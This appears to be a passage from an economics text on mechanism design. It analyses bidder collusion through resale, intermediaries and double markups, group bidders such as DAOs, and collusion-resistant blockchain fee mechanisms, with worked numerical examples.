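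Bidding one's value is still a Nash equilibrium when buyers can resell. If everyone does so, the item goes to the bidder who values it most, so no later trade is profitable. If that bidder loses on purpose, the winner won't resell the item for less than the winner's own value, which is the price the bidder would have paid in the auction. A bidder who overbids to win has to pay the highest value among his rivals, and none of them will buy the item for more. But resale also creates other equilibria, and the bidders may all prefer one of them.

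### The designated bidder

Garratt and colleagues construct such equilibria for an ascending auction in which each bidder knows only his own value. They work as follows:

1. Before the auction, all the bidders see a random public signal, which picks one of them, with equal odds, as the "designated bidder".
2. The bidders share a threshold, $t^*$. Anyone whose value is above it bids up to his value.
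3. If the other bidders' values are below the threshold, they drop out at a price of zero. A designated bidder below the threshold stays in until the price reaches some positive level.
4. If no other bidder is above the threshold, the designated bidder wins for nothing. He then keeps the item or, if his value is low enough, offers it to the others.

The reseller uses the sale rule that earns him the most, given that the losers' values are below the threshold. Roger Myerson worked out such rules in 1981. With one loser, the best rule is a take-it-or-leave-it price. With several losers whose values follow the same regular distribution, it is a second-price auction with a reserve.

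Unlike the ring members in Graham and Marshall's scheme, the bidders do not report their values to a ring center. Ring members who bid below their values in that scheme played dominated strategies, so the ring might have needed a way to enforce the plan. Garratt and colleagues prove that dropping out early is not dominated when bidders can resell.

To see why nobody departs from the plan, consider a bidder below the threshold who isn't designated. He can wait for resale, or he can outbid the designated bidder and either keep the item or resell it. A small increase in his value would raise his payoff from each option by that increase times his chance of ending up with the item. This chance is 1 if he wins and keeps the item, the chance that nobody accepts his offer if he wins and tries to resell, and the chance that he buys if he waits. An owner keeps an item at least as often as a buyer with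 the same value would obtain it, because private information makes some worthwhile trades fail. The payoff from waiting is therefore the least sensitive to the bidder's value.

The designated bidder drops out at a price that makes a rival whose value is at the threshold indifferent between outbidding him and waiting. As a rival's value falls below the threshold, the payoffs from the other two options fall at least as fast as the payoff from waiting, so waiting is best.

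The designated bidder has no reason to deviate either. He already gets the item for free when his rivals' values are below the threshold. To beat a rival whose value is above it, he would have to pay that value, and he couldn't resell the item for more.

### Two bidders

Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.9, and bidders lose nothing by waiting for resale.

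Under value bidding, a bidder with value 0.9 beats any rival with a lower value $x$ and gains $0.9 - x$. His expected payoff is

$$\int_0^{0.9} (0.9 - x)\,dx = \frac{0.9^2}{2} = 0.405.$$

If he is the designated bidder instead, he wins at a price of zero whenever his rival's value is below 0.9, so his expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If his rival is designated and has a value $s$ below 0.9, the rival wins for nothing and offers to resell. He knows only that the buyer's value is between 0 and 0.9, so he picks the price $p$ that maximises $(p - s)(0.9 - p)$, which is $(0.9 + s)/2$. The bidder with value 0.9 accepts and gains $(0.9 - s)/2$, for an expected payoff of

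$$\int_0^{0.9} \frac{0.9 - s}{2}\,ds = 0.2025.$$

The signal gives him each role half the time, so his expected payoff is (0.81 + 0.2025)/2 = 0.50625, which is 25 percent more than 0.405. The resale price he pays averages 0.675, so the designated bidder stays in the bidding until the price reaches 0.675.

The same calculation for other values gives the following expected payoffs.

| Bidder's value | Value bidding | Designated | Not designated | Average of the two roles |
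|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.203 | 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.563 | 0.023 | 0.293 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.810 | 0.203 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.298 | 0.601 |

Every bidder gains at least 0.101, whatever his value. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.070. The bidders get 0.233 of the difference, and the remaining 0.030 is lost because the item sometimes stays with a bidder who doesn't value it most. For example, a reseller with value 0.3 asks for 0.6, so a buyer with value 0.5 turns him down. Resale fails this way in about a fifth of auctions.

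The proportional gain grows with the number of bidders. For a bidder with value 0.9, Garratt and colleagues calculate that the expected payoff rises by 61 percent with five bidders, from 0.118 to 0.190, and by 80 percent with ten, from 0.035 to 0.063.

They also prove that, for any distribution of the bidders' values, some sufficiently low threshold makes every bidder better off whatever his value, even if some bidders are much stronger than others. But a high threshold can make a bidder worse off. Suppose each bidder's value is below 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise between 0.2 and 1, spread evenly within each range. The average value is then 0.2, so a bidder with value 1 expects 0.8 under value bidding. With a threshold of 1, he expects only 0.7. He would usually have won at a low price against a weak rival, but a designated rival asks for at least 0.5.

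Similar equilibria exist without resale, but in them the bidders who drop out play dominated strategies. Without resale, the scheme also has the problem that Condorelli found for cartels without side payments. If lower values are always more likely than higher ones, some bidder with the highest possible value loses from the scheme. Resale compensates such bidders, because they can still buy the item after dropping out.

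A reserve price doesn't necessarily stop the scheme. With two bidders and uniformly distributed values, for any reserve below 1, some equilibrium of this kind benefits every bidder whose value is above the reserve.

### Applying the group tests

Value bidding is a Nash equilibrium, but all the bidders would prefer to deviate from it together. For any number of bidders, it is therefore not a strong Nash equilibrium once they can use a public signal.

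With two bidders, the equilibrium isn't coalition-proof either, because the pair's deviation leads to another equilibrium and is therefore self-enforcing. Since the game has two stages, the plan for the resale stage must also survive a joint deviation, as perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium requires. It does as long as the reseller can commit to his offer. He has already chosen the sale rule that is best for him, so no new agreement can make both bidders better off.

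As with the earlier coin toss, the bidders have to accept the plan before they see the signal. A bidder with value 0.9 who is not chosen expects a payoff of 0.2025 and would rather return to value bidding, which would give 0.405. But that bidder can't gain by deviating alone, and the designated bidder won't agree to return.

This result rules out value bidding but does not establish which equilibrium the bidders will choose. The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.9 fails the same test, because both bidders do better at every value with a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the smallest gain over value bidding from 0.101 to 0.125, and the seller never earns anything. Garratt and colleagues doubt that bidders would go this far, because an item that always sells for nothing would make a regulator suspicious.

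With three or more bidders, the analyst also has to check subgroups of the colluding group. Suppose there are three bidders, the threshold is 0.9, and the designated bidder has a value of 0.3. He wins the item for free and offers it to the two losers in a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.6. The losers can now collude against him. Each tells the other whether he is willing to pay 0.6. If both are, they toss a coin, and the winner of the toss bids 0.9 while the other stays out.

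If values are evenly spread, a loser with value 0.8 whose rival's value is also above 0.6 expects to gain 0.067 from competing and 0.1 from the coin toss. The toss is better for every value between 0.6 and 0.9. It is also self-enforcing, because whoever loses the toss could win only by paying 0.9.

Because of the pair's deal, the three-bidder plan is not self-enforcing when the reseller uses an ordinary second-price auction, so it doesn't show that value bidding fails the coalition-proof test. Value bidding might still fail because of another plan, such as one in which the reseller uses a sale rule that resists collusion. Garratt and colleagues check only whether all the bidders gain from moving to the new equilibrium, and do not check subgroups.

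### Speculators

Resale also attracts bidders who have no use for the item. Garratt and Tröger call them speculators and give an example with one buyer and one speculator in a second-price auction. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and getting the item later is worth 10 percent less to him. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 0 if his value is at most 0.8 and bids his value otherwise, while the speculator bids 0.44.

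When the buyer bids 0, the speculator wins at a price of 0 and offers to resell at 0.4. A buyer with value 0.6 gets 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.18 by waiting and would get 0.6 − 0.44 = 0.16 by outbidding the speculator. A buyer with value 0.9 gets 0.46 by outbidding and would get 0.45 by waiting. The speculator earns 0.16 on average before discounting for delay, and the seller earns 0.088. If both bid their values, the seller earns nothing.

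Both this equilibrium and value bidding are coalition-proof, because neither is better for both the buyer and the speculator. The buyer prefers value bidding, because he then gets the item free, and the speculator prefers this equilibrium, because he profits from it.

When there are several regular buyers, the effect on the seller depends on how often the speculator wins. Garratt and Tröger (2004), in *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale*, find that for every probability above zero, there is an equilibrium in which he wins with that probability. The seller earns more than without resale if he rarely wins, and less if he nearly always wins. In a first-price auction, by contrast, the speculator never makes a profit, because he has to pay his own bid and the buyers raise theirs until he can at best break even. This fits the earlier finding that rings have more difficulty at first-price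 auctions.

More recent papers study speculators in procurement auctions (Deng 2023) and in repeated auctions run by DAOs, organisations that their members govern through blockchain software (Eschenbaum and Greber 2025).

### What makes the check difficult

The designer usually can't see the rules of the resale market. Zheng (2002), in *Optimal Auction with Resale*, shows how much they matter with an example of two bidders, Strong and Weak. Strong's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 dollars, and everyone knows that Weak's is 2 dollars. A seller who posts one price for both does best at 5 dollars and earns 2.50 on average. If he could ban resale, he would offer the item to Strong for 6 dollars and sell it to Weak for 2 if Strong refused, earning 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.60 on average. When resale is possible, he can earn the same amount by selling only to Weak, for 3.60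 dollars. Weak then offers the item to Strong for 6 dollars and breaks even on average.

This works only if Weak can be sure of reselling on those terms. *Robustly Optimal Auctions with Unknown Resale Opportunities* (Carroll and Segal, 2018) considers a similar design in which the middleman has no use for the item. If there is even a small chance that no resale opportunity arises, he refuses the price and the seller earns nothing.

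The case against value bidding depends less on the details of resale. Garratt and colleagues prove their result for a reseller with all the bargaining power, but their argument relies only on general properties of the resale market, such as the reseller getting a share of the gains from trade. A designer who knows only that buyers can resell therefore has good reason to doubt the value-bidding equilibrium.

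Another difficulty is that the resale price depends on what the reseller infers from the bids. In the speculator example, no buyer bids 0.2 in equilibrium, so the equilibrium doesn't determine what the speculator would infer about the value of a buyer who did. Garratt and Tröger assume that he would infer a value of 0.8 and ask for that price, so the buyer has no reason to bid 0.2. Assuming a different belief might lead to a different conclusion about the same bid.

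Joint deviations make such a market harder to check, because members of a group know that a partner dropped out under their agreement, while outsiders may think he dropped out because his value is low. The same bids can then lead to different resale prices depending on who wins. The analysis therefore has to specify how outsiders would interpret bids they never expected to see. The result also depends on which bids the auctioneer publishes.

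Buyers may also resell more than once. In Zheng's model, each new owner designs his own sale, knowing that the next owner will do the same. With two bidders, the seller can often earn as much as if he could ban resale. With three or more, a new owner may favour a bidder the original seller wanted to put at a disadvantage, because of what the new owner has learned about the others. The best biases between pairs of bidders can form a cycle, in which bidder 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Zheng solves the problem only for special distributions of values. Collusion through resale seems less sensitive to further rounds. Garratt and colleagues find that their equilibria survive repeated resale for some distributions, including whenever all the bidders' values come from the same distribution.

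Designers usually replace a complicated game with a simpler one in which people report their values and the rules assign the outcome. Zheng explains that this simplification is less useful when owners can change the outcome afterwards by reselling. The analyst then has to work backwards from the last possible sale and, for a coalition-proof test, examine every group at every stage.

Checking each stage also shows how much depends on the reseller's commitment to his price. For example, the reseller with value 0.3 asks for 0.6, and a buyer with value 0.5 refuses. Both would then gain from a sale at 0.4. If they can talk again, they have every reason to make that sale, and a buyer who expects this may refuse 0.6 even if his value is 0.8. The payoffs in the two-bidder example assume that the reseller never lowers his price.

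### Auctions that withstand unknown resale

One response is to leave buyers no reason to resell. In Ausubel and Cramton's *Vickrey auctions with reserve pricing* (2004), the seller uses the bidders' reports to decide how much to sell, then gives that amount to the bidders who value it most. Honest bidding remains an equilibrium when buyers can resell afterwards. Ausubel and Cramton argue in *The Optimality of Being Efficient* (2001) that if resale exhausts the gains from trade, a seller can't profit from giving the item to anyone but the highest-value bidder.

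Carroll and Segal show that this claim needs a further condition. Suppose one bidder has no use for the item but will learn everyone's value after the auction and can then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He will resell to the highest-value bidder at that bidder's full value, so all the gains from trade are exhausted. The seller does best by selling to this middleman at the expected highest value among the bidders.

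Carroll and Segal instead assume that the seller doesn't know how resale will work and wants the highest revenue he can guarantee. In the worst case for him, all values become public after the auction and the losers compete to buy from the winner. The highest-value bidder can then always buy at the second-highest value, so he can sit out the auction and still gain the difference between the two values. A Vickrey auction gives him the same gain, so no auction that always sells the item can earn more in this worst case. Under any other form of resale, honest bidding in the Vickrey auction is still an equilibrium with the same revenue.

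If the seller may keep the item, he can also set a separate reserve price for each bidder. When at least one bidder beats his own reserve, the item goes to the highest bidder, even if that bidder's bid is below his own reserve. Suppose bidder 1's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and bidder 2's between 0 and 8. Carroll and Segal's formula gives reserves of 5 and about 4.10. If the bidders bid their values of 4.5 and 4.2, only bidder 2 beats his reserve, but bidder 1 wins because he bid more, and he pays 4.2.

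This odd-looking rule removes a reason to manipulate the auction. If the auction instead left the item unsold whenever the highest bidder was below his own reserve, bidder 1 could bid very low, let bidder 2 win, and buy the item from bidder 2 for 4.2. The rule gives bidder 1 the same gain of 0.3 without the resale.

These auctions are robust to unknown resale but not to collusion. Carroll and Segal guarantee that the auction has an equilibrium with at least a certain revenue, and they assume that the bidders play the equilibrium that is best for the seller. They point out that a Vickrey auction with resale can have other equilibria that earn the seller less and that all the bidders prefer. In the two-bidder example, they recommend the ordinary Vickrey auction for a seller who must sell. It guarantees revenue of 0.333 if the bidders play the honest equilibrium, but earns 0.070 if they use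 the designated-bidder plan with a threshold of 0.9.

The methods of Laffont and Martimort and of Che and Kim protect a seller against collusion when buyers cannot resell, but Che and Kim explain that their own results do not extend to resale. Carroll and Segal leave open whether modifying their auction could make its revenue guarantee hold in every equilibrium. *Making Auctions Robust to Aftermarkets* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) also works on designing auctions that later trading does not undermine. Ausubel and Cramton suggest that a seller can mitigate collusion by withholding some of the quantity. With a single item, withholding means setting a reserve price, and in the two-bidder example no reserve below 1 removes every collusive equilibrium.

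## Checking a market with one intermediary between sellers and buyers

The speculators in auctions with resale bought an item and then offered it at a price they set. Wholesalers, advertising agencies and subcontractors routinely do something similar. Such an intermediary can join a coalition with the seller or with the buyers. It can also bring about a collusive outcome among firms that never communicate with each other.

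### Two markups on one product

A seller with no costs sets a wholesale price $w$ per unit. An intermediary buys at that price and sets the retail price $p$. Each buyer wants one unit, and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share $1-p$ of them buys. Profits are per buyer in the market.

The intermediary earns $(p-w)(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=(1+w)/2$. The seller then earns $w(1-w)/2$, which is highest at $w=1/2$. The retail price is therefore 3/4, and a quarter of the buyers buy. The seller earns 1/8 and the intermediary 1/16, and neither can gain by changing only its own price. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each firm adds a markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

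Together the two firms earn 3/16, but they would earn 1/4 at a retail price of 1/2. If they agree to cut the wholesale price to 0.35 and the retail price to 0.50, half the buyers buy, and the seller earns 0.175 and the intermediary 0.075. Both are better off, so the original prices are not a strong Nash equilibrium.

The intermediary would not keep this promise, however. At a wholesale price of 0.35, its best retail price is 0.675, which earns it 0.106 and leaves the seller 0.114, less than the seller's original 0.125. No per-unit price can earn the seller more than 0.125 when the intermediary picks its best retail price. The original prices are therefore coalition-proof if the two firms can agree only on per-unit prices.

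The seller can instead lower the wholesale price to 0 and charge the intermediary a fixed fee for the right to sell the product. The intermediary then keeps all the revenue, so it charges buyers 1/2 and takes in 1/4. Any fee between 1/8 and 3/16 makes both firms better off.

After the intermediary pays the fee, 1/2 is still its best price, because the fee doesn't depend on sales. The seller would like to raise the wholesale price again once he has the money, so the intermediary needs either a contract that fixes that price or delivery of the goods when it pays. With either one, the agreement is a self-enforcing deviation, so the original prices also fail the coalition-proof test.

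| | Wholesale price | Retail price | Seller | Intermediary | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm sets its own price | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| Both promise lower prices | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Free supply for a fee of 0.156 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The buyers gain more than either firm, although they aren't part of the agreement. In the auction examples, successful coalitions took money from the seller, and often the item went to someone who valued it less. Here the coalition removes waste. So when a market fails a group test, an analyst still has to work out how the deviation affects everyone outside the group.

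The result also depends on which moves the model allows each firm. If the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines a fee with a wholesale price, he can demand a fee of almost 1/4 on his own, so the prices of 1/2 and 3/4 are then not even a Nash equilibrium.

### Why firms don't always use the fee

Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2017), in *Bypassing Intermediaries via Vertical Integration*, point out that the right fee may be hard to set, because firms usually hire intermediaries for their local knowledge. Suppose only the intermediary knows whether the market has 100 buyers or 40. Selling at 1/2 brings in 25 in the large market and 10 in the small one. The intermediary would refuse a fee of 15 in the small market. If the seller asks for 10, the intermediary keeps 15 in the large market, so it has a reason to say that the market is small even when it is large.

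A seller who could see the intermediary's revenue could tie the fee to it. Mookherjee and colleagues argue that this fails when the intermediary can fake its accounts or secretly pay the people it deals with. But they also cite studies of several American industries in which manufacturers and retailers moved away from simple unit prices and so avoided the double markup. A model that allows only unit prices would predict too high a retail price in those industries.

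### One agent for rival sellers

Suppose two rival firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If they compete, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If they collude, each charges 1 and earns 0.5. The collusive price is hard to sustain, because a firm whose rival charges 1 can earn 0.563 by cutting its own price to 0.75. But the cut reduces the rival's profit to 0.375, and their total profit falls from 1 to 0.938. Anyone who collected the profits from both products would therefore leave both prices at 1.

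Rival firms can put someone in roughly the position of a single intermediary by hiring the same marketing agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, model firms that independently choose an agent, a price and a way of paying the agent. In one equilibrium, the firms set the collusive price and pay the agent a commission, even though they could tie the agent's pay to what the agent does. Bernheim and Whinston describe this as competing firms "selling out" to a single party.

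The group tests are poorly suited to this case because the firms reach the collusive price without any joint deviation. Each does what is best for itself given the others' contracts. At that price, the firms have nothing left to gain by colluding. A model without the agent would predict competitive prices, with the firms' distrust of one another preventing collusion. The customers, who pay 1 instead of 0.667 in the example, have no part in the arrangement and can't undo it.

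*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), a later paper by the same two economists, studies the general problem of several parties who each try to influence one agent. In its model, the parties' separate payments always get the agent to take the resulting action at the lowest total cost. The action is efficient only under a further condition on what the parties could achieve by colluding. Rivals who share an agent therefore don't always reach the result they would have chosen together.

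### One agent for several bidders

An agent who bids for several buyers can submit only their highest bid. In the one-item auction with values of 10, 8 and 3, an agent for the two strongest bidders would win at a price of 3, just as a ring would. A ring needs a secret agreement to do this, but the agent needs only ordinary contracts with its clients. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore treat a bidding ring as a kind of intermediary.

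The posted price for a seller who doesn't know who represents whom also applies to intermediaries that act in their own interest. The seller's sales depend on how many clients an intermediary buys for. Among the clients who value an item at more than the posted price, let $\tau$ be the smallest share for whom the intermediary will buy. An intermediary that maximises its clients' total gain buys for all of them, so $\tau = 1$.

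An intermediary that maximises its own profit adds a markup. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller charges $r$, the intermediary charges $(1+r)/2$, so half of the clients willing to pay $r$ buy. In the earlier example with 20 buyers, 10 items and a price of 2/3, the seller sells about 6.6 items on average and earns 4.4 if the buyers bid for themselves. If one profit-seeking intermediary represents them all, the seller sells about 3.3 items on average and earns 2.2.

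Aggarwal and colleagues show that $\tau$ is at least $1/e$, about 0.37, for any distribution with a rising hazard rate. This means that the higher the price, the more likely a buyer still willing to pay it is to drop out at the next small increase. The seller's guaranteed share of the highest possible total value is proportional to $\tau$, so it falls from about 12 percent to about 4 percent when $\tau$ is $1/e$.

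### Intermediaries that hold their own auctions

On an online advertising exchange, an advertiser often bids through a network, which first holds its own auction among its clients and then bids in the seller's auction. In *Auctions with intermediaries*, Feldman, Mirrokni, Muthukrishnan and Pai (2010) study networks whose clients can't go elsewhere. They find that the networks choose reserve prices at random from an interval.

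Suppose two intermediaries each have one client, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller runs a second-price auction with no reserve. Each intermediary quotes its client a price, payable only if the intermediary wins, and bids that amount if the client accepts. If both quote the same price and it is above 0.5, each would gain by quoting slightly less, because its client would accept more often. If the common price is below 0.618, each would gain by quoting slightly more, because it would then outbid the other whenever both clients accept. Every price is above 0.5 or below 0.618, so in any equilibrium where both intermediaries use the same strategy, they must randomize their prices.

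Without intermediaries, the seller's best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of buyers. Muthukrishnan and Pai find that with intermediaries it falls as the number of buyers grows, though never to zero.

*Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which one intermediary controls every bid that reaches the seller. The intermediary sells one bidder the exclusive right to decide which bids to forward. That bidder forwards the cheapest set of bids that gets the item. In a second-price auction with no reserve, this is a single bid, and the price is 0. With a reserve of 0.5, the bidder pays the seller 0.5. Every auction without randomisation therefore works like a posted price, and Liu and colleagues prove that randomising doesn't earn the seller more.

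If the seller moves first, the intermediary's best reply is to set a reserve above his price. With one buyer whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller charges 1/2 and the intermediary charges 3/4, as in the opening example. With two such buyers, the seller's best price is 0.535, and the intermediary raises the lowest price a buyer can pay to 0.768. The seller then earns 0.220 on average, compared with 0.417 in the best auction without an intermediary. So the seller's best price rises with the number of buyers when one intermediary controls them all, whereas it falls when many intermediaries compete.

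How much the seller loses depends on how common very high values are. If the buyers' values come from the same distribution, with a rising hazard rate, a well-chosen posted price gives the seller at least 23 percent of what he would earn without the intermediary. If the distributions differ, he gets at least 14 percent.

But suppose one buyer's value is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds $x$ is $1/x^{1.1}$, up to a very large upper limit. A seller who deals directly with the buyer charges 1 and always sells. With an intermediary, the seller still charges 1, but the intermediary adds 10 because there is a small chance that the buyer's value is far above 11. The buyer accepts with probability 0.072, so the seller earns 0.072 and the intermediary 0.715. Liu and colleagues show that other distributions of this form can make the seller's share arbitrarily close to zero. Again, both firms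 and the buyer would gain from an agreement to charge 1, with a fee to divide the proceeds.

The order of moves also matters. In the example with one buyer and evenly spread values, if the intermediary commits to its markup first, the profits reverse, so the intermediary earns 1/8 and the seller 1/16. If both commit at the same time, each adds 1/3, the final price is 2/3, and each earns 1/9. The buyer is then better off than when one firm moves first.

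This doesn't hold in general. In the example with rare high values, each firm's best markup is ten times the other's. When the firms move at the same time, the markups rise until their total reaches the upper limit, and both firms earn almost nothing. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is 1, any two markups that add up to 1 are a Nash equilibrium, and it is strong because the firms already share everything there is to gain.

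### Groups that bid as one

An intermediary can distort an auction even if it makes no profit. In November 2021, more than 17,000 people formed a group called ConstitutionDAO and raised about 47 million dollars to bid for an original copy of the United States Constitution. Sotheby's treated the group as a single bidder, and it lost the auction. *When Bidders Are DAOs* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) studies auctions of this kind, in which all members of the winning group can enjoy the item.

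The group has to collect the price from its members, who would like to understate their values and let others pay. A safe rule is to bid the largest amount that some subset of the members would split equally, and to exclude everyone else from the item. Suppose 1,000 members have values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. These add up to about 7.5, but the top member alone would pay 1, the top two would pay 1/2 each, the top three 1/3 each, and so on. The group therefore never bids more than 1 and would lose to a single bidder with a value of 1.01.

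Bahrani and colleagues prove that no other truthful arrangement guarantees more, as long as the group treats members with equal bids equally. In the worst case, the loss grows roughly as the logarithm of the group's size. This loss comes from the members' private information, so it would remain even if every organiser were honest.

### Buying from suppliers through an intermediary

The same two markups appear when a buyer purchases through an intermediary. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the buyer, and a supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who deals directly with the supplier offers 1/2 and earns 1/4 on average. If the buyer goes through an intermediary that doesn't know the supplier's cost, the buyer offers the intermediary 1/2, the intermediary offers the supplier 1/4, and the buyer earns 1/8 on average.

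With two suppliers, the buyer has to weigh this loss against the risk that they will collude. The buyer could make one supplier the main contractor and let it subcontract to the other. *The Organization of Supplier Networks* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2004) proves that the buyer always earns less this way than by contracting directly with both, even though the suppliers can collude.

In Che and Kim's example, the buyer pays more when one supplier is the main contractor. Two suppliers compete for one job, with costs evenly spread between 0 and 1. Che and Kim's collusion-proof design gets the job done for 2/3. If supplier 1 is instead the main contractor and its own cost is $c$, it does best to offer supplier 2 only $c/2$. With costs of 0.6 and 0.4, supplier 1 offers 0.3, supplier 2 refuses, and the more expensive supplier does the job. If supplier 1's cost is 1, it offers 1/2 and its expected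 cost is 3/4, so the buyer has to pay 3/4 to be sure that the job gets done.

The other option is an outside intermediary that deals with both suppliers. Mookherjee and Tsumagari find that this never helps the buyer if the suppliers' products are substitutes, but can help if the products are complements and the intermediary knows a lot about the suppliers' costs.

The table shows the buyer's average profit in the simplest version, in which the project is worth 1 and each supplier's cost is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The informed intermediary knows both costs exactly and pays the suppliers no more than their costs. The figures for direct contracting are the highest the buyer could earn if the suppliers didn't collude.

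| | Direct contracting | Informed intermediary | Uninformed intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either supplier can do the job (substitutes) | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.220 |
| The buyer needs both suppliers (complements) | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.019 |

When either supplier can meet the buyer's needs, the buyer benefits from competition between them, and an intermediary that controls both ends that competition. The possibility of collusion between the suppliers doesn't justify accepting this loss, because a procurement version of Pavlov's auction earns the buyer 0.417 even if they collude.

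When the buyer needs both products, the suppliers don't compete with each other, so an intermediary can't remove any competition between them. Each supplier holds out for a margin above its cost, and each margin makes the project less likely to go ahead. An intermediary that knows both costs replaces the two margins with one. It gets both products at cost, and the buyer offers it 2/3 for the pair. The project then goes ahead whenever the costs add up to no more than 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the buyer contracts directly. If the intermediary doesn't know the costs, its margin is added to the suppliers' margins, and the buyer does worse than in either of the other cases.

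A buyer can also take over the intermediary and keep its former owner as an adviser. In the model of Mookherjee and colleagues, a multinational company buys the local firm that supplies it. It then contracts directly with the worker who makes the product, and compares the worker's account of the cost with the former owner's. To limit collusion between the two, the company has to weaken the former owner's incentives. If there was a double markup to remove, the company still earns more than before, not counting the fixed cost of running the larger organisation. The gain disappears if the company gives the former owner full authority over the worker's contract, because that brings back the old arrangement.

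### Block producers

When users bid for space on a blockchain, the block producer, or miner, assembles the next block and chooses which bids to include. The protocol then decides which of the included transactions to confirm, what each user pays and how much of that goes to the producer. It can also "burn" (destroy) part of the payment. Liu and colleagues regard the producer as the seller of the space, so they see no intermediary. But if the protocol is the seller, the producer is an intermediary between it and the users.

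Suppose a block holds three bids, and the protocol confirms the top two and charges each of them the third bid. With bids of 9, 7 and 2, the two winners pay 2 each and the producer receives 4. This is a Vickrey auction, so each user does best by bidding honestly. But the producer can ask the third user to bid 6.9. The winners then pay 6.9 each, and the producer can share the extra 9.8 with the third user. The producer could also submit a fake bid of 6.9.

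Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, explain why designers worry about this coalition more than about groups of users. Users come and go and have trouble finding each other, whereas the large producers are well known, and software on the blockchain can enforce a side contract. Since the members can pay each other, what counts is the coalition's total payoff. Researchers in this field usually ask for three properties:

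- Honest bidding is a dominant strategy for every user.
- The producer can't gain by leaving out bids or adding fake ones.
- No coalition of the producer and up to $c$ users can raise its total payoff by any deviation.

Ethereum's fee rule, EIP-1559, has all three properties when the block has room for everyone. The protocol sets a price and burns it, and anyone willing to pay gets in. If the price is 5 and a user values inclusion at 3, the producer and that user would together lose 2 by including the transaction. When a block is full, users compete by adding tips for the producer, as in a first-price auction, and honest bidding is no longer the best strategy. Removing tips doesn't solve this, because a user left out of a full block would pay the producer secretly to take someone else's place. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) reports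 5,840 full blocks among 256,595 in early 2024, or about 2.3 percent.

Chung and Shi proved that if blocks have limited space, no mechanism can both make honest bidding a dominant strategy and resist a coalition of the block producer and a single user, unless it never confirms any transactions. This holds even for randomized mechanisms.

### Coalitions of everyone

A coalition of the producer and a few users can profit at the expense of other users. One might ask for less, namely that the producer and all the users together can't gain at the expense of the protocol. Chung and colleagues note that the first two properties make honest behaviour a Nash equilibrium, and that this weaker requirement asks whether the equilibrium also survives a deviation by everyone at once. They prove that even this is impossible when space is limited. For mechanisms without randomness the argument is short:

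1. The mechanism must confirm the highest bids. Otherwise a user with a high value who was left out could swap bids with one who got in, and the total would rise.
2. The amount burnt can depend only on how many bids the mechanism confirms. Otherwise the group could imitate a block that burns less.
3. Let $m$ be the largest number of bids the mechanism ever confirms. If more than $m$ users have very high values, it must confirm the top $m$, or the group would gain by imitating a block with $m$ confirmed bids.
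4. Since honest bidding is dominant, each winner pays the lowest bid with which he would still have won. This is the highest losing bid.
5. The producer can therefore add a fake bid just above the highest losing bid. The winners pay more, the burn stays the same, and the producer keeps the difference.

Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion for mechanisms without randomness. They also found that a randomised mechanism can guarantee at most 84.2 percent of the highest possible total value.

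Some mechanisms withstand collusion between the producer and one user but not between the producer and two users. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) proves that larger coalitions need no separate check if the mechanism breaks ties consistently. In that case, if the producer and more than two users can profit from colluding, so can the producer and some pair of users.

Gafni breaks the large coalition's plan into steps, each changing one user's bid, and shows that one of these steps is profitable in itself. That user may still have no single partner who gains enough. If the change costs the user 10 and three others gain 4 each, no pair gains overall. Gafni therefore splits the change into much smaller ones, until at least one other user gains more than the first user loses. This makes collusion look more dangerous, since producers often have only seconds to recruit users, and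 two are much easier to recruit than a thousand.

### Ways around the impossibility

The proofs assume that a fake or inflated bid costs nothing if the mechanism doesn't confirm it. But Bitcoin users can't withdraw a posted transaction, so a later block may confirm it and charge for it. Chung and Shi show that if cheaters bear any fraction of this cost, however small, there is a mechanism that withstands collusion between the producer and any chosen number of users. It confirms a random selection of the highest bids and burns part of the payments. The smaller the fraction, the fewer transactions it can confirm.

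Another response is to question the assumed coalition, as Ferreira and colleagues did. A producer who doesn't know the users well enough to collude with them can still act alone, as a monopolist. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) describes a producer who threatens to leave out every user who doesn't privately pay an extra 5 dollars. The producer gains if any user pays, so Ethereum's rule isn't safe against this threat, even though it is safe against the coalitions when blocks have room.

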